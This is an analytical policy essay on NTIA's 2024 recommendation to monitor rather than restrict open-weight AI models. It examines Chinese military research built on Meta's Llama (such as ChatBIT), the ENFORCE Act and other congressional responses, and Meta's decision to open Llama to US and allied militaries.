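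Suppose a test shows that a new closed model can find and exploit software flaws without human help. No open model can do this yet, but officials now have reason to expect one that can. Before one appears, they can study the danger, warn the owners of vulnerable systems and decide whether to restrict open models with this ability.

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between leading closed models achieving a new capability and open-weight models achieving the same one. A restriction works best during this period, so a shorter runway gives officials less time to act. In its February request for comment, NTIA had asked the public to estimate the delay between comparable closed and open models. The final report recommends that the government keep measuring that delay.

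Falling training costs are one reason runways end. An endnote in the report cites "Mosaic's Law", a rule of thumb from the former chief executive of the AI company Mosaic that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls by three-quarters each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6 million in two years. Many more developers could then afford to train one, and any of them might publish the weights.

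Closed models are useful for forecasting only while they are ahead. If an open model is the first to gain a capability, there is no advance warning. NTIA therefore advised tracking how quickly open and closed models improve relative to each other, to identify when an open model was about to catch up with or overtake a closed one. Foreign developers can also end the warning period by releasing an open model with the same capability, a difficulty the agency did not discuss in this context. An American restriction can make full use of the warning only if the first open model with the new capability would otherwise have been American.

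### When the government could act

NTIA said officials should consider intervening once a risk has crossed its thresholds "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". Earlier in the chapter it wrote "sufficiently outweigh", and it defined neither phrase. "Substantially" sets a higher bar, since it implies that the government should leave a model alone even if its risks are somewhat greater than its benefits. NTIA justified its caution by saying that access restrictions would heavily burden developers and users of open models, and so "should require significant evidence of risk".

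This condition is hard to apply to foreign armies. The agency called the marginal risk to military and intelligence research unknown, and its estimate of the geopolitical benefits rested mostly on predictions about allies. An official would have to compare, for instance, somewhat better planning software for the PLA with somewhat wider use of American models in the Philippines, and the report provides no common measure for the two.

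If the condition were met, the government's strictest option would be to stop all public distribution of a model, including access through an API. Its milder options would be to allow public access only to versions hosted by the developer, require a licence before release, set rules on who gets which capabilities, or order hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. NTIA thought that existing laws "such as the Export Administration Act" might authorize these measures, or that Congress could pass a new law, but it did not examine the legal questions in detail. The act was an odd example, because Congress had repealed most of it in 2018 through the Export Control Reform Act.

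Of the measures on this list, export law is the best suited to keeping technology from foreign armies. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had advised the Commerce Department not to impose export controls on dual-use foundation models yet, but to prepare them in case they became relevant. NTIA quoted this advice in an endnote. It recommended that the government maintain the ability to intervene, but did not recommend drafting export rules.

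NTIA expected that measures other than restricting models would often reduce risk most effectively. Its examples include limits on dangerous physical materials, better filters for fraudulent emails, and tighter access to data about chemical and biological weapons. Such measures make sense against criminals in the United States, but American officials cannot regulate a PLA software laboratory. The nearest equivalent for a foreign army is probably the chip controls, which open weights partly undermine.

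### The monitoring template

NTIA's *Appendix* works through one example, the risk that AI models let more people make a weapon, and in smaller teams, raising the chance that "a domestic malicious actor" will make one and use it. The two indicators are how much specialized education a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help and where that person can get the materials. Experts would begin by red-teaming the best open and closed models, and would also check whether a model can suggest materials that are easier to obtain.

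The template has four numbered options:

- **0:** do nothing;
- **1:** limit the release of weights, and the use of closed models, for certain kinds of model;
- **2:** make particular materials harder to get;
- **3:** add security checks when customers fine-tune closed models through an API on sensitive data, such as biological data.

The two indicators together determine which options an agency should consider:

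| Source of materials | Average person | Specialized bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Specialized master's degree | Specialized doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
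| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In NTIA's example, someone with a specialized master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon with materials from a specialty supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The table's entry for this case is "1 or 2", meaning that the government should consider restricting either certain classes of models (1) or the materials (2). If it chose the materials and began tracking purchases, the case would move down a row, but the options would stay the same. If it went further and licensed sellers and buyers, the case would reach the bottom row, where the table recommends doing nothing more. If a later model then made the same weapon possible for a hobbyist, the entry would change to 1, because the materials would already be tightly controlled and only the models would be left to restrict.

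The agency stressed that the template illustrates a way of making decisions and that subject-matter experts should write the actual templates. Even as an illustration, it fits awkwardly with the rest of the report because Option 1 covers open and closed models together. The table therefore cannot be used to identify when open weights alone deserve a restriction, which was the purpose of the marginal-risk test.

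NTIA's template is even less helpful for assessing foreign armies. NTIA explicitly distinguished its case from that of scientifically sophisticated actors who create more potent weapons. The template's table tracks how far a model lowers the barrier for people with less training, and its doctorate column never includes restricting models. An army can employ people with doctorates, and it may mainly want to do things it can already do, but faster and at lower cost.

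The report gave the president no matrix, indicator or threshold for deciding how much use of American models by a foreign military, such as China's, would justify a change of policy. Withers had suggested one possible indicator in a comment, proposing that the government regularly assess whether adversaries have non-public datasets that could be used to fine-tune leading models in ways that threaten American security. NTIA may have intended to leave foreign military use to the Pentagon and the intelligence services, since it wrote that agencies already monitoring AI risks in their own fields "should be deferred to".

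### Whether monitoring comes too late

Two of NTIA's own statements can be used to argue against its recommendation. The agency admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks from foundation models or respond to them effectively, and it warned that evidence might arrive only after a release. Together, these statements suggest that a government waiting for proof could get it too late for a restriction to achieve much.

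*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that even good tests can underestimate a model's capabilities, because improvements made after release can make it much more capable than the tests showed. It calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation before the release of any model suspected of being able to create weapons of mass destruction, and says that publishing the weights of a model with that ability is irresponsible.

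Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a more general objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that demanding very strong evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and point out that calls for evidence-based policy also served to delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. However, their proposal has a lot in common with the first step of the NTIA procedure, since they want governments to begin by actively helping people identify and study the risks of AI. They conclude that the United States could do much more of this.

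Monitoring also does not rule out restriction. The Center for AI Policy, for example, wanted to keep high-risk weights from becoming widely available and also asked for better methods of forecasting when highly capable AI might arrive.

The report answers the charge that monitoring acts too late by pointing to the policymaking runway. Officials can usually see a dangerous capability in a closed model before an open model has it, so they can act before the open model acquires the capability or causes harm. Cody Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, similarly defended the recommendation in *NTIA’s Balanced Approach*. Venzke called it more than "wait and see" because it asks the government to invest in the staff and infrastructure it needs to assess harms and respond to them.

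This answer is sound, but it depends on preparation. By the time a closed model provides the warning, the government needs tests that can detect the capability, a threshold, legal authority and enough time to use it. Biden's order allowed 270 days just for the consultation and the report. If open models are less than a year behind, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, a government that starts drafting a rule only after the warning could easily finish too late. The agency had sketched indicators and responses for weapons made by domestic attackers but not for foreign military use, where even an early warning would have left officials without an agreed way to decide what to do.

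## What the Chinese military papers using Llama showed

Some Chinese military researchers have published papers on their use of American model weights. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, 1 November 2024) described several Chinese papers on work that used Meta's Llama models. The same day, Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published a longer analysis, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. The best-known of the papers, on a chatbot called ChatBIT, had come out in June, a month before NTIA wrote, without citing a source, that some foreign actors were already experimenting.

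### ChatBIT

ChatBIT answers questions for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material such as news reports and websites. Six researchers presented it in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), published in the Chinese journal *National Defense Technology*. Three of them, including the lead author, worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The other two belonged to institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body: the Military Science Information Research Center and the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The researchers acknowledged a grant from Beijing's natural science foundation. This looks like a university project with PLA partners rather than a weapons programme.

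The researchers believed that existing language models make up too many facts for military intelligence work. They collected about 100,000 military dialogue records from the internet and used them to fine-tune a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. According to Pomfret and Pang, they wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to give reliable information for operational decisions. After improving the model, they meant to explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

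Zhang and colleagues tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot, on questions of military knowledge. They scored the answers with two standard measures of word overlap. BLEU counts how many of the words and short phrases in a model's answer also occur in a reference answer, while ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference answer occurs in the model's. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both answers share in the same order. ChatBIT led Vicuna by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L.

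These leads are small if the scales run to 100, as is usual. They are also weak evidence of progress on the problem the researchers set out to solve, because word overlap does not measure truth. If the reference answer gives a missile's range as 300 kilometres, an answer with the same wording but a range of 3,000 kilometres scores almost full marks. A model trained on military dialogues will also tend to use military vocabulary, which raises its score even if its answers are no more accurate.

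Cheung gives two of the paper's examples. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of two Chinese metrics for evaluating weapons. Fine-tuning could plausibly have produced both gains, but two examples chosen by a model's developers are weak evidence of its reliability.

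### The "90 percent" figure

Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. The figure refers to Vicuna, not ChatBIT, and is wrong even for Vicuna, but readers could easily conclude from it that the PLA had something close to GPT-4.

The percentage goes back to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a blog post by the university researchers who built that chatbot. They put 80 questions to several chatbots and had GPT-4 grade the answers out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points, 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 itself was not tested. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and asked for more rigorous tests. A lead of two or three points over Vicuna in word overlap, on military questions only, cannot be converted into a percentage of GPT-4.

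Vicuna is also a poor baseline for ChatBIT because both derive from Meta's models. LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared, at a cost of around $300. Comparing the two therefore shows what the military data added, but not what the researchers gained by starting from an American model.

### Which Llama the researchers used

Accounts conflict on whether ChatBIT's base was the first LLaMA, with its restricted release, or Llama 2, which anyone could download from the start.

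Versions of the Reuters story identify the Llama model differently. The one in Pakistan Today has "an earlier Llama 13B", while The Japan Times (2024) printed "an earlier Llama 2 13B". Another version dates Meta's release of Llama 2 13B to February 2023, which mixes up two models, since Llama 2 came out that July. Cheung also names Llama 2 but describes a model from February 2023 trained on one trillion tokens (fragments of text), which fits the first LLaMA. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion. Later publications also disagree. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, names Llama 2, while *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report on Chinese military intelligence from the security company Recorded Future, has "Llama 13B".

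The original paper should carry the most weight, and in it Zhang and colleagues call their base model "LLaMA-13B", without a "2". It was therefore very probably the first LLaMA, but this is not certain because researchers sometimes use the older name for Llama 2 as well. The comparison with Vicuna does not help, because LMSYS released a version of Vicuna based on Llama 2 in August 2023.

If ChatBIT was built on the first LLaMA, the researchers either had Meta's approval or used a copy that spread after the March 2023 leak. ChatBIT would then be good evidence that restricted sharing does not keep a model from the PLA. It would be much weaker evidence about what happens when a company publishes weights for everyone, though many people interpret it that way.

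### Jamming, simulated forces and policing

Two of the other papers are more directly about open release, because their authors used Llama 2.

Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, studied how a fighter might jam enemy radar to protect itself. Llama 2 chose the general jamming settings, and a separate program, which learned by trial and error, made the moment-to-moment adjustments. Cheung reports that the combination raised reward scores by about 25 to 31 percent in a simulation. Reward scores count points given for actions the simulation's designers consider good, so a 31 percent rise does not mean that 31 percent more aircraft would survive. The result makes signal jamming, one of the less likely military uses on NTIA's list, somewhat more believable. A language model is too slow and imprecise to control a jammer directly, but it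 may help another program choose a strategy.

Researchers at an institute of the arms maker NORINCO explored using models such as Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. The model would analyze the terrain and threats, make decisions for each unit and vary its behavior so that trainees could not predict it. Cheung reports no measured results, only the researchers' expectation that exercises would become more realistic.

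The police papers deal with more ordinary office work: extracting facts from reports, summarizing incidents and sorting them by type so that officers can respond to the urgent ones first. Cheung mentions a study in Yueqing, Zhejiang province. These uses matter for human rights, but they have little to do with the PLA.

### The dispute over what the papers prove

Cheung told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts "systematically researching and trying to leverage" open models, especially Meta's. The papers support that claim. Several institutions had applied the same family of models to different military problems and published the results under their own names. In his article Cheung goes further, writing that the adapted models "are improving the country's national defense capabilities". The results he describes don't show this, because they come from question-and-answer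 tests, simulations and proposals. Pomfret and Pang found no statement that ChatBIT was in service and could not confirm its capabilities.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president for AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that most models train on. Pineau had an interest in playing the case down, and her comparison is unfair. Meta had already trained the underlying model on a trillion tokens, and Vicuna's developers fine-tuned that model with fewer records than ChatBIT's. But she also questioned what new capabilities the researchers had achieved, and the published scores give good support to that doubt.

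William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thought the United States could not keep China "out of the cookie jar" because the two countries' best AI scientists collaborate too much. He did not dispute that the work was real, only that a restriction would be effective. His argument applies better to ideas than to weights, because a Chinese scientist who learns a method from an American co-author would still need a lot of computing power to reproduce the model.

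Seven months later, Haver looked for signs of actual use in patents and military procurement records. She identified three likely cases in which the PLA or the defense industry had bought, or tried to buy, generative AI for intelligence work. As she describes them, none involved Llama. The nearest thing to a Llama-based product was a "military large model" sold by DataExa, a company that lists PLA commands among its customers. It is built on a platform that combines Llama with other models, but DataExa's promotional video shows the intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM, a Chinese model. Haver concluded that it remained unclear to what extent the PLA would adopt these tools and how well they would work. She also warned that their developers have a reason to exaggerate.

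### What Chinese models could already do

*Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, May 2024) addresses this more directly than ChatBIT does. In the paper, researchers at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, described choosing a base model for a virtual staff officer. They ran LLaMA-7B and two 6-billion-parameter versions of the Chinese model GLM on two older graphics cards in a simulated closed network. They rated all three usable for picking out military names and places, and good enough to serve as a reference when drafting plans, but they marked LLaMA down for its weaker Chinese and objected that an American company controlled it. They chose GLM and demonstrated it by drafting a march plan for an earthquake rescue.

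Cheung cites this paper for Llama's poor grasp of Chinese but does not mention that Cui and colleagues picked a Chinese model instead. The omission is awkward because he presents Llama as a preferred base for military work. Still, Cui and colleagues tested a smaller LLaMA than the one behind ChatBIT, gave verbal ratings instead of scores, and wrote that Chinese models in general still trailed foreign ones by a wide margin. Their choice shows that a Chinese model was adequate for one job, not that Chinese models were as good everywhere.

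Other Chinese developers seem to have treated Llama and Chinese models as largely interchangeable. In an October 2024 patent application, a NORINCO institute based an intelligence model on ChatGLM, a Chinese model. In December, ChatBIT co-author Geng Guotong and others applied for a patent on a tool that writes Chinese news briefs from English websites. Haver found that their application lists Llama alongside three Chinese model families.

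### ChatBIT under the marginal-risk test

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met all three conditions. ChatBIT meets one and fails another, and it is unclear whether it meets the third.

ChatBIT meets the condition that the risk must differ between open and closed models, because the researchers had the weights on their own machines. Online services, all of them Chinese, sometimes blocked the direct military questions that Cui and colleagues put to them, and a military network with no internet connection could not use such services. The difference was probably modest for ChatBIT itself, which used public data. In a June 2024 patent application, another institute of the Academy of Military Science discussed fine-tuning a closed OpenAI model through its API for similar work. The difference would be much larger for a successor trained on secret reports.

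The evidence is not enough to determine whether the risk is greater than that from other technology and from AI models outside the definition of a dual-use foundation model. ChatBIT's base has 13 billion parameters, which exceeds NTIA's size threshold of 10 billion, but nothing in the paper suggests that it has the dangerous capabilities the definition also requires. Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna, not with a search engine or a smaller model. A competent analyst with a search engine could have answered the question about the Army Research Laboratory. The Aiwu tests suggest that models below the threshold can handle some similar tasks, which weakens the case that ChatBIT poses a greater risk than smaller models, but nobody tested those models and ChatBIT on the same questions.

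ChatBIT does not meet the condition that the risk must come from future releases, beyond the risk from weights already public. Its base model had been circulating since early 2023, well before the NTIA report. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), Meta similarly called a single outdated model "irrelevant" when Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American companies or faster. This is right about ChatBIT, but it does not settle whether later models would add risk. Judging by the papers, Chinese military researchers will probably try the next good American model too.

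Measuring how much a new open-weight model helps the Chinese military would require fine-tuning it and the best competing Chinese model on the same military data, then comparing them on work that officers need done. Cui and colleagues came closest to this, but they compared only three small models and gave no numerical scores.

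## How Congress and Meta responded to the Llama papers

Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation published accounts of the Chinese papers on 1 November 2024, four days before the US presidential election. The government did not restrict open weights, but within a week two senior House Republicans called for stronger protection of American AI, the Pentagon said it would keep monitoring competitors, and Meta opened its models to the US military.

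### The calls in Congress

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was among the first to respond. Meyer (2024) reported in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that McCaul posted on X that China's use of "applications like Meta's Llama" for military purposes showed the need for export controls to "keep American AI out of China's hands". He had in mind the ENFORCE Act, which he had introduced in May.

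John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In a statement on 8 November, *Moolenaar* (2024), he responded to the Jamestown findings by calling for "a critical reassessment of how we protect our technological edge from exploitation". He named no specific measure, but he was an original sponsor of the ENFORCE Act, so he probably meant wider export controls. The accompanying press release described ChatBIT as a platform that supports the PLA with real-time intelligence, although nobody had shown that the PLA was using it.

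McCaul wanted the government to have more power to restrict American AI, and Moolenaar's statement suggested that he did too. Neither recommended monitoring, which NTIA had recommended three months earlier.

Democrats seem to have said little in public about the Llama papers, but several supported McCaul's bill. LegiScan's *US HB8315* lists eight Republican and four Democratic sponsors. Democrats Susan Wild of Pennsylvania and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the party's senior member on Moolenaar's committee, introduced the bill with McCaul and Moolenaar. Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar jointly urged the Biden administration to go ahead with a broad framework for AI exports, and Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published their recommendations for keeping sensitive technology from the CCP.

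No member of Congress appears to have sent Meta a public letter about the Chinese papers, although Hawley and Blumenthal had sent one about the LLaMA leak in 2023. According to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), six Democratic senators wrote to Meta and five other companies in March 2026, but they asked about the US Defense Department's use of AI, not the PLA's.

### What the ENFORCE Act would have allowed

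The Bureau of Industry and Security can block exports of advanced chips but lacks clear authority over AI systems themselves, and McCaul wanted to fill that gap. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) gives the example of a leading American company that sells its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence.

The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It would have let the president require Americans, wherever they are, to get a licence from the Commerce Department for:

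- exporting a "covered artificial intelligence system", re-exporting it or transferring it within a foreign country;
- other activities that may support the design, development, production or use of such a system.

The committee explained that the second power would let the bureau make American laboratories carry out security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. The bill did not require the government to use either power.

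The bill's definition of a covered system closely follows that of a dual-use foundation model in Biden's executive order and gives the same three examples of danger: weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks and escape from human control. But it is broader, because it sets no minimum size and covers models that make such weapons much easier to build for "experts or non-experts", whereas the order mentioned only non-experts. Including experts makes the bill better suited to concerns about foreign military laboratories. This definition was to apply for up to a year, until the Commerce Secretary wrote a permanent one in consultation with the departments of State, Defense and Energy.

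Under the interim definition, the bill would probably not have covered the model behind ChatBIT, which had shown none of the three dangerous capabilities. The definition gives those three only as examples, so officials could have argued that military planning or radar jamming also poses a serious risk to national security. But they would have struggled to show that this model was good enough at either. McCaul was therefore using the Llama papers to promote a bill aimed mainly at more capable systems.

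### Whether the bill covered published weights

McCaul was inconsistent about open models. On 22 May 2024 he told his committee that the bill would let the bureau control closed systems "without stifling U.S. innovation or affecting open-source models", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). In November he cited Llama, the best-known American open model, when arguing for the same bill.

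The text as introduced is closer to what he said in November. Its definition of an AI system explicitly includes model weights, with no exception for weights a developer has published. It also allows licence requirements for "items that are not subject to control" under the existing export-control provisions, a category that could include published software.

The day before the committee voted, the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute warned in a joint letter (ACLU, 2024) that Commerce could effectively ban the online publication of AI systems. Publishing a system on the open internet would count as an export because it makes the system available abroad.

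Existing rules exempt "published" software, which the public can get and pass on without restriction. The groups doubted that this exemption would protect models whose licences limit their use. Llama's licence forbids military use and requires services with more than 700 million users to ask Meta for permission. If such terms took a model outside the exemption, Meta's ban on military use would have made Llama easier for Commerce to control without stopping the PLA from using it. The groups asked Congress to make clear that the exemption covers open models.

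The groups also raised the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley*, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. It is much less clear that weights are speech, since people do not read them to exchange ideas. But the bill covered whole AI systems, including any source code, so the groups thought a court might demand evidence that the risks were real and the restrictions narrow. In May 2024 they knew of no evidence beyond "speculative supposition" that AI appreciably increased the three listed dangers. The ChatBIT paper, published the following month, would not have helped the government much in such a case, because it concerned none of those dangers.

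The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 3. In November, Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* still said the bill could effectively prohibit American developers from releasing open-weight models.

### Why no restriction followed

The ENFORCE Act never became law. The committee vote is the last action listed in the American Institute of Physics tracker *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act*, and the bill expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. When the Llama papers made news, the House and Senate both still had to pass the bill, with about two months left.

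Well-organized opposition may explain why the House had not voted on the bill earlier. SIIA, the software industry's trade association, which has nearly 400 members, argued in *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024) that licensing would delay American releases and so create an opening for foreign companies. It also argued that licences were unsuited to AI because developers keep adjusting their models, and noted that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended export controls on chips instead. The objection about constant adjustment is weak for open weights, since each published file is fixed and the Commerce Department could assess it before release. Meta was also lobbying against the bill, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024).

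SIIA proposed that Congress let the executive order's reporting process mature before deciding whether to go further. The process had little time to mature, because President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The executive branch showed little interest in a restriction either. NTIA had just advised against one, and the Pentagon's response to the Llama papers was mild. Its spokesman, John Supple, told Pomfret and Pang that the Defense Department recognized both benefits and drawbacks in open-source models. "We will continue to closely monitor and assess competitors' capabilities," he said, whereas NTIA's monitoring was meant to follow the models and their risks. Supple did not say whether the Pentagon considered the Llama papers important, and a short reply to reporters is weak evidence of what its analysts thought.

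NTIA's advice was legally compatible with McCaul's bill, the ENFORCE Act. NTIA wanted the government to be able to restrict future models, and the bill would have given the government a clearer power to do so. But NTIA saw less urgency than McCaul did. It did not see a sufficient case for restricting the weights then available, while McCaul treated Chinese use of Llama as proof that the United States needed export controls on AI.

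Congress as a whole was also less united than the 43–3 vote suggests. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force on AI found limited evidence for restricting open models, according to The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI*. The task force advised Congress to keep monitoring the models' risks, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*. Its position was close to NTIA's and came a month after Moolenaar called for a reassessment.

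Physical chips have remained an easier target for Congress. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which McCaul used to chair and Brian Mast now leads, voted 42–2 for a bill requiring export licences for certain AI chips. It also voted 47–0 to commission a report on China's AI capabilities, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

### Meta opens Llama to the US military and its allies

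Meta first disowned the Chinese work. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Pomfret and Pang that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta could hardly enforce its ban on military use against the PLA, though American defense contractors could not easily ignore its licence terms.

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta made an exception to its usage rules, opening Llama to US agencies working on defense and national security and to contractors supporting them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg 2024) and named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning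 it for work closer to combat, such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses. These tasks resemble the ones the ChatBIT researchers hoped to explore.

The announcement was probably not a hasty reply to Reuters. Meyer doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partnerships in a couple of days, but thought the company was partly trying to head off the kind of political reaction that the story provoked.

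Meta then extended the exception to allies. In late 2024 it allowed national-security use by the United States' Five Eyes intelligence partners, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Joel Kaplan (2025), Clegg's successor, announced that Meta was adding France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and European Union institutions. He wrote that Meta would consult the US government before adding more countries. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, announced a government-wide arrangement for using Llama, which it said would spare agencies from negotiating individually (GSA, 2025).

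Kaplan wrote that Llama suits secret work because governments can fine-tune it on classified data and run it on their own secure computers, or on devices in the field. But Meta could provide these advantages to the Pentagon and its allies by supplying the weights privately under contract. The military benefits are therefore a good argument for giving the weights to these governments, but a much weaker one for releasing the weights publicly.

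### The argument for an American standard

Clegg also argued for publication because he expected the world to settle on an open-source standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. He thought this standard would become part of infrastructure, manufacturing and finance, so America and other democracies would be better off if it was American rather than Chinese.

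Meta was already making this case before the Llama papers became news. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024) reported in March that Meta had warned NTIA that foreign technology might "become the global norm" under a restrictive approach. Microsoft (2026) and other signatories were still making this argument in an industry letter of August 2026, urging the United States to lead in open-weight AI and saying it could extend American technological leadership.

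Meta had a commercial interest in this argument. A licensing rule could have blocked its future releases, and if developers worldwide had built their software around Llama, Meta would have gained considerable influence over its competitors. Government use also makes Llama more respectable to other customers. This interest doesn't make Clegg wrong, but he offered no evidence that dependence on Llama would give Washington any influence over the countries that adopted it.

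The comparison with Linux and Android is also doubtful. Replacing an operating system usually means changing a lot of other software, while developers can often switch language models with modest effort. The Chinese military researchers who listed Llama alongside three Chinese model families in a patent application evidently thought several models would serve their purpose. If other users can switch as easily, being the standard brings less lasting influence than Clegg suggested, although companies that have fine-tuned a model and built tools around it would still have some reason to keep using it.

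### Whether a restriction would have denied the PLA anything

By the time McCaul introduced his bill, LLaMA had been circulating for 14 months and Llama 2 for about ten, so no export rule adopted then could have taken either model away from the PLA.

A rule in force before February 2023 might have done more, because Meta would have needed a licence to share LLaMA with researchers abroad and, later, to publish Llama 2. The ChatBIT team and the aircraft engineers would probably have used a weaker Chinese model, since Cui and colleagues still rated Chinese models well behind foreign ones in May 2024. The Chinese AI companies that learned from Llama's design would have lost more. Even so, the capabilities in the Chinese military papers were modest enough that losing them would have made little difference to the PLA.

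A Just Security article, which CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) dates to 7 November, concludes that policymakers should not overreact. It calls the Llama model in question ancient by AI standards. It notes that some Chinese models ranked in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, and that Chinese firms can also copy closed models by training on their outputs. In its view, limiting American open models would keep little from China and give China a large part of the global market.

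An opinion piece in The Hill similarly compared the PLA's use of these models to finding value in Windows XP, citing Chatbot Arena rankings of 98th for Llama 2 and 155th for Llama 13B. But those rankings come from votes on general chatbot answers, which do not measure military usefulness, and an old model can be good enough for a narrow task after fine-tuning. The better reason to dismiss this case is that the PLA had substitutes, including small Chinese models that had proved adequate for some staff work.

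The warning about the global market is harder to assess. If foreign customers could not download new American models, some would surely choose Chinese ones. However, Chinese open models have spread widely without any American restriction, so a restriction would cause only part of any further shift. How large a part would depend on how many American models the rule covered, and Just Security gives no estimate.

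The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, agreed that this use of Llama was not very worrying. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.5 already rivaled Meta's Llama 3 70B on most available benchmarks. But the foundation thought Meta would make a "grave mistake" if it kept publishing weights once its models gained powerful cyber or biological capabilities, because China could then "leap-frog to the state of the art overnight". The foundation also wrote, incorrectly, that the PLA already had a Llama-based model "deployed". The papers do not show this.

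The foundation's argument about future models depended partly on a forecast that chip controls would increasingly hold China back, so that the best American models would pull further ahead and become more valuable to copy. Early evidence went against this. OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, and China's DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) judged to be on a par with o1. One quick catch-up does not prove that the gap will always be small, but it shortens the delay a restriction can be expected to cause.

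The failure to stop past use therefore does not show whether restrictions on stronger models would help. Restricting a new American model would deny the PLA something if the model was clearly better than every open model from elsewhere and nobody stole or leaked the weights. The benefit would last until another developer published an equivalent, which, judging by recent releases, would probably take months rather than several years. That delay would hardly matter for summarizing reports, but if a model could find and exploit software flaws on its own, a few months could give defenders time to fix many of them. This is a reason for the government to have the legal power to restrict models ready, but it does not show that the government should have used that power on Llama.

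### Senator Hawley's export ban

Senator Josh Hawley, who had questioned Meta about the 2023 leak, proposed much stricter measures on 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's success had alarmed Washington. His office described his aim as "cutting China off from American ingenuity" in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*.

Senator Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would make it illegal to export AI technology or intellectual property to China, starting 180 days after enactment, with criminal penalties for deliberate violations. The ban would apply to any technology, including software, that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, however weak. The ENFORCE Act would instead have let officials decide which dangerous systems needed a licence.

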